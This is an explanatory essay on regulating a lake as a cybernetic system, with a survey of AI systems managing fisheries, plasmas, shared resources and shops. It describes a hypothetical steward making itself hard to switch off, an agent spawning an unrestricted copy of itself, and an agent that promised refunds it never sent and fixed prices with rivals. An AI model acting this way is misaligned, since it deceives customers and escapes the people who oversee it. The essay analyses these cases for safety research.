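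A simplified lake shows why smoothing one period can disturb another. Suppose the weather adds a random amount of phosphorus each year, above or below the average, with a standard deviation of one unit. The steward cannot cancel this year's storm, because it has already happened, but it can change next year's input in response. It might allow some extra phosphorus after a wet year, so that the input falls back gradually instead of suddenly, or it might cut the input sharply to compensate. The table gives the standard deviations that result:

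| Next year's adjustment | Change from one year to the next | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Repeats 60% of this year's shock | 1.23 | 4.94 |
| Reverses 60% of this year's shock | 1.98 | 1.67 |

The steward in the second row has the smoothest yearly record but the least predictable ten-year total. That total may matter more, because phosphorus accumulates in the mud. Engineers know this trade-off as Bode's law. In a linear system, no controller can change the sum of the logarithm of the variance over fluctuations of every length. The engineer Gunter Stein compared it to a box of dirt, where digging a hole in one place makes a heap in another.

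Ecosystems are nonlinear, and Carpenter and colleagues say that no equally complete law exists for them. Their conclusion therefore rests on three models, which they chose because all three have tipping points. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a model study of human foragers, also reports a trade-off between reducing variance and staying safe. Neither result shows that smoothing always does harm or how large the effect would be in a real lake.

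Smoothing can also hide information. An ecosystem's fluctuations usually become larger and slower as it approaches a tipping point, so a steward that suppresses them may also remove the warning. The flat record that makes Ashby's better water-bath a good one would be a drawback in a lake that people are still trying to understand. The lake's supervisors could recover part of the information by studying how hard the pumps had worked, but they still would not learn how the lake behaves at oxygen levels that the steward never allows.

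### Limits on a few variables

A steward can instead set limits for the essential variables and let everything else vary. *Knowledge infrastructure and safe operating spaces in social–ecological systems* (Anderies, Mathias and Janssen, 2018) describes sustainability this way, as steering through a limited space of acceptable futures.

Holling discusses warm-blooded animals as an apparent counterexample to his own theory, since they hold their temperature within a narrow range and have thrived. Five mechanisms, including sweating and producing heat, keep the temperature steady. Each is fairly inefficient, but their working ranges overlap, so one can compensate for another. They also let the animal go out in the cold and the heat, so its surroundings vary more while its body stays steady. In Ashby's terms, the animal holds one essential variable steady by varying its responses a great deal.

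Holling concluded that reducing variation "inevitably" makes the regulated part less resilient. He noted that the range of internal temperatures animals can survive is about 40°C wide in cold-blooded land animals, 30°C in cold-blooded water animals, and 20°C in warm-blooded animals. These figures fit his claim, but they compare very different groups of animals, so they cannot show that steadier temperatures caused the narrower ranges. They are still some reason to hold only a few variables tightly.

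Viability theory, a branch of mathematics associated with Jean-Pierre Aubin, offers a way to find which states are safe under a set of limits. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. It is the largest regulating set that any steward with the same equipment could have.

A small version of the lake has few enough states to work out the kernel by hand. It leaves out the water and keeps two limits, at least 400 tonnes of fish and a living wage for every household. Each year the steward either sets a quota of 100 tonnes, which pays the wage, or closes the fishery. In a closed year the council pays the wage from a fund that nobody tops up. A stock of 400 or 450 tonnes grows by 50 tonnes a year before fishing. At 500 tonnes, the most the lake can feed, the stock replaces a catch of 100 tonnes within the year.

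Three stock sizes and enough money for zero, one or two closed years give nine possible states, all within the limits today. The kernel is the set of states left after crossing out every state from which each possible action leads outside the limits or to a state already crossed out, and repeating until nothing changes.

1. At 400 tonnes with an empty fund, fishing reduces the stock to 350 tonnes and closing leaves the households unpaid. Cross it out.
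2. At 450 tonnes with an empty fund, closing again leaves them unpaid, and fishing leads to the state crossed out in the first round. Cross it out.
3. At 400 tonnes with money for one closed year, fishing reduces the stock to 350 tonnes, and closing leads to 450 tonnes with an empty fund. Cross it out.

A fourth round removes nothing, so the other six states form the kernel:

| Fund can pay for | 400 tonnes | 450 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
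|---|---|---|---|
| No closed years | lost | lost | safe |
| One closed year | lost | safe | safe |
| Two closed years | safe | safe | safe |

A steward that held the catch at 100 tonnes would be safe only in the right-hand column. From 450 tonnes the stock would fall to 400 and then to 350, however much money the council had. Allowing the catch to vary raises the number of safe states from three to six. At 400 tonnes with a full fund, for example, the steward has to close the fishery for two years and can then fish every year.

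The kernel also fits Holling's definition of ecological resilience, which is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system. The three states with 500 tonnes of fish can support the same catch. With two years' money in the fund, the lake would still be safe if a disease suddenly killed 100 tonnes. With one year's money it could survive a loss of 50 tonnes but not 100, and with an empty fund it could survive neither. A steward judged only on its catch would have no reason to protect the fund.

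A kernel is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. In the modelling study *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, linking biodiversity to ecosystem functioning reduced the number of starting states that led to a sustainable outcome. A steward whose model omitted that link would classify some unsustainable starting states as safe.

Leaving a variable free does not guarantee that it will vary. A steward with limits only on stock and wages might still breed one hardy strain of perch, because a uniform stock is easier to predict. Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation. To follow it, the council would need another limit, such as a minimum number of spawning grounds in use. Deciding which kinds of variation are critical takes ecological knowledge that the rule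 does not supply.

### Who decides what healthy means

Some ecologists have treated health as something scientists can measure. In 1992, Robert Costanza proposed an index that multiplies an ecosystem's vigour (how much it produces), organisation (the diversity and connections of its parts) and resilience. If such an index worked, a steward could measure the lake's health, and nobody would have to vote on the limits.

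The ecotoxicologist Glenn Suter objected in 1993 that ecosystems are not organisms, and that an index that combines unlike quantities has no clear meaning. The fisheries scientist Robert Lackey later argued that people who call an ecosystem healthy are expressing a preference about its condition. Definitions of ecosystem management can mix an ecosystem's condition with what people want from it. One definition, in a collection from the Ecological Society of America, describes a system meant to maintain or enhance "ecosystem health and productivity" while producing commodities that people need.

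The index may not rank a clear lake above a green one. The green lake produces a great deal of algae, so it has vigour, and its green state is stable in the Lake Mendota model, so it is also resilient. Only its organisation might lower its score. Shrubs that have replaced grass on a ranch are resilient too, because they are hard to remove. Anyone who ranks the clear lake higher has to give diversity, drinking water or fishing more weight than productivity and persistence, and no instrument can measure what that weight should be.

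Ashby avoided this difficulty because he mostly discussed animals, whose essential variables follow from what they need to survive. A lake that turns green is still a lake, so survival doesn't determine which of its variables are essential. The trout in it and the people who drink from it do have essential variables in Ashby's sense, but their needs differ.

Measurement is still essential once somebody has chosen the limits. Whether the water holds five milligrams of oxygen per litre is a matter of fact, and so is whether a given state belongs to the kernel. These facts can also help people choose the limits. Suppose the birdwatcher wants the minimum stock raised to 500 tonnes. In the small lake, three safe states would remain. Suppose the fishing co-operative wants a wage that requires a catch of 150 tonnes a year. The stock can replace only 100 tonnes a year, and the fund would eventually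 run out. The council should know before it votes that the kernel would then be empty and no steward could keep both limits for ever.

A steward could reasonably calculate the kernel for each proposal, but it should not choose between the proposals. If it were scored on how reliably it stayed within the limits, it would do best with limits that are easy to keep, such as those that allow the lake to stay permanently green. The people who live with the results have a better claim to decide, though neither cybernetics nor ecology can settle how much say to give upstream farmers, future residents or the fish.

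### Bounded goals for an AI

Limits may also make an AI steward safer for the people around it. The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have several bounded goals, as animals do, instead of one quantity to maximise. An animal needs enough food, water, warmth and rest, and too much of any of them harms it. An agent with goals like these has little to gain from extreme measures, because pushing one variable too far misses its target and usually upsets the others. Once every variable is close to its target, the agent can stop. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction and shutdown more readily than a maximiser.

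His simplest formula for the agent's reward is

reward = −Σ *w*ᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of each goal. Squaring makes large failures count for much more than small ones. With equal weights, a lake four steps from its oxygen target and perfect in everything else scores −16, while a lake one step off on all four essential variables scores −4. Reducing the oxygen error from four steps to three gains 7 points, and reducing it from one to zero gains 1. The agent therefore tends to work on whatever is worst. Pihlakas reports using goals of this kind for 15 years in software that plans work schedules.

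This formula has a flaw for stewardship, because it penalises even acceptable variation around the target. If the target for oxygen is 7 milligrams per litre and the limit is 5, a steward loses a point each time the level swings to 6 or 8, although it never comes near the limit. A steward with this reward would try to smooth the lake, with the risks that Carpenter and colleagues found. Pihlakas writes of ranges that are good enough. A better formula would give no penalty inside the range and a growing penalty outside it.

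A more serious objection is that an AI with a bounded goal can still keep raising the probability of achieving it. A critic of Pihlakas imagined an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. Once they are there, the AI can raise the chance that they stay there from 99.99% to 99.9999%, perhaps by building a fortress around the bin. Suppose its designers make it lazy by penalizing every action. It could then rent a computer and run a copy of itself without the penalty, and the copy would pursue certainty without restraint.

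Pihlakas replied that such a copy would have drawbacks. An agent with many goals would be responsible for any damage the copy did to its other goals, and building more walls would bring diminishing returns. He also said that the owner of the paperclips presumably wants to take them away and use them. He presents bounded goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

The objection is stronger for a steward than for a paperclip maker, because a steward's job never ends. Cutting the lake's annual risk of leaving its limits from 1% to 0.1% raises its chance of lasting fifty years without a failure from about 61% to 95%, and cutting the risk to 0.01% raises that chance to 99.5%. The first improvement is worth a good deal of effort. The second is worth much less, as Pihlakas's argument about diminishing returns implies, but it is still worth something, and a powerful steward might achieve it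 with little effort by buying up the farms, banning boats, or making itself hard to switch off in case its replacement was careless.

His reply works only if the steward's other goals cover what those measures would damage. The council could limit the land and money the steward controls, and require that people can always replace it. To limit the steward's pursuit of certainty, the council could also set an acceptable level of risk, such as 0.1% a year, and give no reward for reducing the risk further. These additions would not help against harms that nobody thought to list, or against a steward that got another system to do the work outside its limits.

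Experiments could show which side is closer to the truth. Researchers could put otherwise identical agents in charge of the same simulated lake, telling some to maximise a quantity, some to hit targets and the rest to stay within ranges. They could then offer each agent a series of purchases, each cutting an already small risk by a factor of ten, and record when it stopped buying. If Pihlakas is right, agents with bounded goals would stop early and leave the lake alone while all was well. If his critic is right, they would keep buying whenever it was cheap, and some would create helpers without the same restraints if given the chance. Researchers have begun to test whether language models keep to bounded goals at all. Good behaviour by an agent that cannot build a capable helper would be weak evidence about one that can, so the tests would have to include agents with that ability, inside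 a simulation they cannot leave.

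## What AI systems have shown when put in charge of a complex system

AI systems have run simulated fisheries, real plasmas, shared lakes and small shops, so some of the claims about range and knowledge can be checked against results. Most of these AI systems had to maximise something, such as a catch or a bank balance, so they were not stewards in the full sense. They still had to keep the system they ran going, because a collapsed fishery or a bankrupt shop stops earning.

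### Learned rules for fishing

Carl Boettiger's group at Berkeley has used reinforcement learning to train AI systems to manage fisheries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) reports an early test with one species, where the best policy was known to be leaving a fixed stock in the water and catching everything above it. The trained system came close to this rule without being given it, and left slightly more fish than necessary.

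*Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) made the task harder. Its simulated sea contains two competing fish species and a predator that eats both. The manager sees all three population sizes exactly and decides each year what share of the fished species to catch. A run lasts 200 years but ends early if any population, normally between 0.5 and 1, falls to 0.05. The study compared a small neural network with two simple rules, one leaving a fixed stock and the other catching a fixed share.

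When boats fished only one of the species, all the managers did about equally well. When they fished two, the network scored higher, and its runs rarely ended early, as runs under the simple rules often did. The predator was usually the species that nearly died out. The network cut fishing when the predator became scarce, but the simple rules ignored it. The network kept its advantage when one species' growth rate halved over the first century.

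The network calculates two catches from three numbers without making forecasts, so its success shows that regulation can work without an explicit model. It also shows the value of better information, since the simple rules ignored the animal most at risk. A simple rule with one extra line, such as "halve the catch when the predator is scarce", might have done as well, but the study didn't test one.

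In the one-species version, the network also learned to fish hard when the stock was very low. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think it picked up this habit early in training, when collapses were common and taking the last fish earned more than leaving them. The network soon learned to avoid such low stocks, so it had few chances to unlearn the habit. A steward with a good record could have a similar fault for years. The scoring would not have corrected the habit late in a run either, because the penalty for a near-extinction was 100 points divided by the year. It fell from 100 points in the first year to half a point in the last.

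A later study, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024), gives the manager less information. It simulates walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. In most years few young fish survive, but about one year in forty produces 10 to 30 times the usual number. The simulation tracks 20 age classes, while the manager sees only the total weight of fish in a survey and, in one version, their average weight. Both measurements contain random errors of about 10%. Each year for 1,000 years, the manager sets the share of fish to be caught.

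The table gives the average scores for two aims, the largest total catch and the largest catch of fish more than ten years old:

| Rule | Uses | All fish | Old fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share every year | nothing | 237 | 96 |
| Standard Canadian precautionary rule | total weight | 229 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule, tuned by computer | total weight | 253 | 89 |
| Neural network | total weight | 250 | 93 |
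| Neural network | total and average weight | 249 | 127 |

For total catch, a rule with three adjustable numbers did as well as a network with thousands. Scores varied by about 25 points from run to run, so Montealegre-Mora and colleagues treat all five results as essentially equal. They were surprised that giving the network the average weight of the fish didn't improve total catch. It also didn't help when they rewarded steady catches. But it raised the catch of old fish by about 30%, because the network could use it to detect when a large generation was still young and wait for it to grow.

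That 30% may be slightly too high. The precautionary rule becomes the constant rule if both its thresholds are set to zero, so a perfectly tuned version could never score less than the constant rule. It scored 89 against the constant rule's 96, so the search did not find the best simple rules. Even so, the result supports a careful reading of Ashby's law, in which an extra distinction is worth making only if the good set depends on it. The winning strategy would suit the forty households badly, because it stopped fishing for years after a large hatch and then caught up to three-quarters of the vulnerable fish in a single year.

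*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares learned managers of a simulated fishery with a rule that always takes half the largest sustainable catch. The rule avoids collapse without learning or surveying the stock, but people catch only half the fish they safely could.

### Accurate forecasts and poor catches

These networks worked without forecasts. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) gave simulated managers explicit forecasting models and found that the more accurate model could produce the worse result. In one example, a manager had to protect cormorants while allowing catches of striped bass and of the herring that both species eat. Using a model that predicted the bass and cormorants well led to a steady decline and achieved 38% of the best possible score. Using another model, whose forecasts were far off, was almost optimal.

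For example, suppose a lake can support 1,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of X tonnes grows each year by 0.4 × X × (1 − X/1,000) tonnes. Growth is fastest at 500 tonnes, so the best long-term plan is to leave 500 tonnes in the lake each year and catch the 100 tonnes they add.

One manager has the right figure for the lake's capacity but believes that fish multiply twice as fast as they do. This manager also leaves 500 tonnes, because the growth rate doesn't affect the stock size at which growth peaks. The forecast is double the actual growth every year, 200 tonnes instead of 100, but the catch is still as large as it can be. A second manager believes that the lake can support only 700 tonnes of fish and that the growth rate is 0.52. This manager leaves 350 tonnes and correctly forecasts 91 tonnes of growth. The catch is 9% smaller than it could be and the lake holds 30% fewer fish, but nothing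 in the records suggests a mistake.

Learning from experience doesn't necessarily help. In a similar one-species simulation by Boettiger, a manager started with 99% confidence in the model that gave better catches, then updated that confidence by comparing forecasts with surveys. The manager came to prefer the more accurate model, and both the catch and the stock ended up lower than they would have been without learning.

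This result is evidence against choosing a steward's model by its forecasting record alone. It is weaker evidence against the view that a steward needs a model, since the successful manager had one that was right about the stock size at which growth peaks. To detect the trap, supervisors would have to let the stock rise above 350 tonnes for a few years and see whether it grew faster.

### Holding a plasma in place

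A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The plasma can escape control within thousandths of a second. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the magnets of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. Engineers normally use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape.

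The network held the plasma in a series of shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second. It had many more possible responses than any of the fishery managers, and it needed them because one coil cannot control both the height and the shape of a plasma. It also had to act quickly, since the same 19 coils would have been useless if adjusted only ten times a second.

While running, the network converted measurements directly into voltages. But Degrave and colleagues had trained it entirely in a simulator built from the physics of plasmas and magnets. They knew where the simulator was unreliable and designed the training to keep the network away from those conditions. The knowledge that Conant and Ashby thought a regulator must have was therefore available, but much of it was in the simulator and the designers' minds.

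Later, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control*, improved the accuracy of the plasma shapes by up to 65% in simulation and tested the new controllers in Lausanne. The original network tended to leave a lasting error in the plasma current. They reduced it by giving the network a running record of its past error, which brought the method closer to classical control. The integral rule for the lake's air pumps uses the same remedy.

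Other researchers have designed a controller around a forecast. A plasma can suddenly tear, which may end the experiment and damage the machine. By the time a tear is visible it may be too late to correct, as with the phosphorus in the lake's mud. In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a model on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict how likely a tear was. They then used the model to train a controller that adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape. The controller kept the pressure high while holding the predicted risk below a limit.

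In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak then under construction in Massachusetts. The companies planned to use a fast simulator to search for good ways of running the machine before it was finished. No comparable simulator exists for a lake. The physics of magnetic fields is the same in Lausanne and Massachusetts, but the mud in one lake may store far more phosphorus than the mud in another.

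### Language models that stop balancing

A language model can start work from a description of the task, without a simulator. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether such models could keep variables in balance over long runs. In one task, the model managed a renewable resource that it could use up. In two others, it had to hold one or several variables near their targets, where too much was as bad as too little. In the last, it had to balance goals that had no upper limit but brought diminishing rewards.

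At every step, the model read the current values and its rewards as text and chose its next action. The models often did well at first, but some then began to push one variable ever higher, ignoring its target or neglecting the others, even though the rewards still showed that this was a mistake. The failures followed recurring patterns and appeared when the text was still far shorter than the maximum the models could process.

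The models failed because they could not keep applying the same policy. Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem both take that ability for granted, so neither explains these failures. The models had the relevant facts and could take actions that would have kept the variables in balance, and they had chosen those actions correctly for many steps. A few lines of code, working like a thermostat, could have held a single variable near its target indefinitely.

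The experiment also bears on Pihlakas's argument for bounded goals, because writing a target into a model's instructions doesn't ensure that the model will act as though it had one. Models have improved a great deal since the first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, so newer ones may behave well for longer. A council would want evidence from runs as long as the steward's intended term, because good behaviour at the start of a run didn't predict later behaviour.

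### Several agents on one lake

In the tests so far, one manager controlled everything. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource. In the fishing version, the lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tonnes. The fishery counts as collapsed if less than five tonnes are left.

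Together, the agents can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, which would give each of them 120 tonnes over the simulation's twelve months. But with seven open-weight models of the time, from Llama-2-7B to Mixtral-8x7B, every run ended in the first month because the agents emptied the lake, catching 20 tonnes each on average. Stronger models did better, but none sustained its resource in more than 54% of runs across all the scenarios.

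The agents had been told how fast the fish multiply. *Cooperate or Collapse* attributes most of their failures to an inability to work out how their actions would affect the whole group in the long term. Agents did better when they were told in their instructions what would happen if everyone took the same amount. They had to model the other agents as well as the fish, which supports the view that a steward needs a model of its whole system. A fixed limit of ten tonnes per agent would also have saved the lake, but someone would have had to calculate it and the others would have had to obey it.

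Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments and added newer models. They confirmed that large models could sustain the resource with or without the hint, while small ones needed it. They also found that strong models could lead weak ones in the same group to fish sustainably. That is encouraging for the lake's ten bays, provided that a greedy, persuasive agent can't lead the others to overfish.

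Better reasoning doesn't always improve cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had agents decide how much to pay into a common fund and whether to spend money on punishing those who paid little. Some ordinary language models cooperated reliably, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often paid little and benefited from the others' payments. The game has no fish stock, so it tests cooperation but not knowledge of an ecosystem. The result suggests that an agent can use an accurate model of the other agents to exploit them.

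A central regulator can also let agents decide how much to catch and change their incentives instead. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021), a learned policymaker set prices for simulated harvesters. The fish stock fell to 34% below its natural level under ordinary market prices and 28.5% below under the policymaker. When fish were scarce, it fell to 97.3% below under market prices and 82.1% below under the policymaker. A policymaker rewarded only for sustainability still let a scarce stock fall to 63.3% below its natural level. Setting prices helped, but this regulator may have needed another control, such as the power to close the fishery.

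### Running a shop

Running a shop poses many of the difficulties a steward faces, since orders take days to arrive and customers have plans of their own. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, 2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and can search for products, email suppliers, set prices and keep notes. It reads its sales, stock and messages as text, and a run can last hundreds of simulated days.

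The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it had started with. A typical failure began when a model assumed that goods had arrived because their delivery date had come. It tried to stock the vending machine with the missing products and, instead of waiting, decided that something had gone badly wrong. One model declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. As in the balancing tasks, these breakdowns were not clearly connected to the model's memory filling up.

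The mistake about deliveries supports Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. The agent could have checked the stock but chose to trust its expectation. A rule to check first would have helped more than extra notes or a longer forecast.

Andon Labs later released a second version that lasts a full simulated year. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished it with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. The company estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. It promised refunds it never sent, and in a version with competing machines it arranged prices with its rivals. Its higher score therefore came with some of the dangers that a wider range of action brings when an agent has one quantity to maximise and no limits on its methods.

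In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It took requests from employees, ordered stock and set prices, while people did the physical work. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop expanded to other offices. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic largely credited procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Anthropic had also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeping agent disciplined, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

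A version of the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars in the same period, as journalists persuaded the shopkeeper to give things away. The journalists kept inventing new arguments after the old ones had failed, a kind of disturbance that none of the simulated fisheries contained. The shopkeeper could not prepare a reply to each argument, but a limit on discounts that no conversation could change would have buffered the shop against all of them.

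### A judge that cannot see the requirements

Shops and fisheries differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of knowledge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tries to isolate that effect in a much smaller system. One language model answers an instruction that contains constraints, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A second model, the judge, reports what is wrong with the answer, and the first model revises it. A computer program then counts how many constraints the revised answer satisfies.

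The judge received none, 63% or all of each instruction's constraints. After one revision, the share of satisfied constraints fell by 12 percentage points when the judge had none, rose by 4.2 points when it had 63%, and rose by 4.8 points when it had all of them. Providing 63% of the constraints therefore gave most of the benefit of providing all of them.

The uninformed judge was a regulator that could act without information about what was wanted, and it was worse than no regulator. In a run with 1,080 answers, its reports led the first model to repair 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, without a report, the same model repaired 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds with the uninformed judge, on a subset of 300 answers, the share of satisfied constraints fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

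Kumar and colleagues present their comparison of a judge shown none, 63% or all of the constraints as a test of requisite variety. It fits that description only loosely, because they changed what the judge could see but not its range of possible reports. The constraints also define the good set, so a judge without them is like a warden who orders changes to the lake without having been told its limits. The experiment shows that a regulator has to know what counts as good, which is a more basic requirement than having a model of the system.

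Their question-answering test comes closer to withholding knowledge of the world from the judge, which saw the question and the answer but not the source text that contained the facts. The judge's reports lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points, but an instruction to revise without a report lowered it by 3 points, so most of the loss may have come from the revision itself.

Another comparison did vary the reports. A score from one to five, which carried 1.56 bits on average, led to a gain of 3.6 points. Free-text comments led to a gain of 5.9 points. An exact list of the broken constraints led to a gain of 7.4 points, even though such lists took fewer forms than the judge's own lists of faults. Accuracy mattered more than the number of possible messages, which is consistent with Ashby's law, under which variety is necessary but not sufficient.

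The benefits of an informed judge were less certain than the harm from an uninformed one. On the same 300 answers, simply telling the first model to revise gained 5.9 points, more than the fully informed judge did. With a different judge, the uninformed version again did harm, and the informed one gained 7.1 points. The researchers ran the comparison of none, 63% and all of the constraints only once, and the partial lists were in a different format from the full ones. Of the predictions they wrote down in advance, they tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set.

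### The cases side by side

| System | What it sensed | What it could do | Explicit model in use | Time span | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-species fishery | all three populations | set the catch of one or two species | no | 200 simulated years | better sensing, without a model in use |
| Walleye lakes | total weight, sometimes average weight | set the share caught | no | 1,000 simulated years | simple rules, unless the age of the fish matters |
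| Fishery run on forecasts | stock size | set the yearly catch | yes | 100 simulated years | a model that is right about the decision |
| Lausanne plasma | 92 measurements | set 19 coil voltages | no | up to about two seconds | wide range and speed, with a model in training |
| Balancing tasks | values and rewards as text | choose the next action | no | many steps | simple rules |
| GovSim | fish stock and other agents' messages | set its own catch and talk | no, but the agents knew the growth rule | up to 12 simulated months | a model of the whole group |
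| Vending machine and shop | sales, stock and messages | order, price and negotiate | no | up to a simulated year, or months in an office | checking and fixed procedures |
| Judge of answers | an answer and some of its constraints | report faults | no | one to three revisions | knowledge of the good set |

"No" in the fourth column means only that nobody gave the system a separate model to use. A network may still contain one that developed during training. None of these studies can rule this out, because none tried to recover a world model from its system's choices, as Richens and colleagues did with an agent.

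The fishery and plasma controllers also relied on a model during training, whether or not they contained one afterwards. The walleye network practised for six million simulated years, which took less than two hours. The simulation used equations fitted to real lakes. If the equations had left out a disease, the network could not have learned to respond to it. Sceptics can fairly say that such a controller runs without a model, but it is not evidence that good regulation arises without one.

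None of the cases in the table resembles a lake with forty households. The fisheries are simulated, the plasma can be restarted the same afternoon, and the shop lost a few hundred dollars. Nobody has yet seen how an AI system behaves when a mistake is permanent and the people affected can vote, move away or break the instruments. However, anyone with a simulator could test the disagreement about range and models more fairly than these studies have.

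### An experiment that would separate the views

Such a test would use one simulated lake, with phosphorus in the mud, a fish stock that can collapse permanently, and households that react to quotas. Each controller would receive the same records of forty years under human management, which is about what a real steward might have, and would never practise on the lake.

The researchers would vary three things. The equipment could be a sluice alone, a sluice and pumps, or a sluice and pumps plus quotas and payments to farmers. The sensors could cover the water alone or both the water and the mud. The controller could be a simple rule tuned to the records, a network trained to turn readings directly into actions, or a planner that builds a model from the records and uses it to compare plans. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. Each would run a thousand lakes for fifty years, and its score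 would be the share of lakes that never left their limits.

Each view predicts a different pattern. If range matters most, the three controllers should score about the same with the sluice alone, and all should improve as they receive more equipment. The researchers could calculate in advance the best score that each set of equipment allows, as with the viability kernel of the small fishery. If having a model matters most, the planner should do best even when the equipment is the same. Its lead should grow when harm is slow to appear and when the council changes the limits halfway through. If the sceptics are right, a simple rule should match the planner once both can see the mud.

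A thousand lakes would be enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. If the network and the planner performed equally well, the researchers would need to check whether the network had formed its own model. They could do this by testing how accurately its choices reflect the lake's true probabilities. If they found an accurate model, the result would support Conant and Ashby rather than the sceptics.

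The same design could test central control by comparing one steward for ten bays with ten stewards that together have the same sensors and equipment. Half the runs should also include something absent from the records, such as wetter springs or a new pesticide. Someone other than the simulator's builders should write the simple rules, because the builders would already know about the mud.
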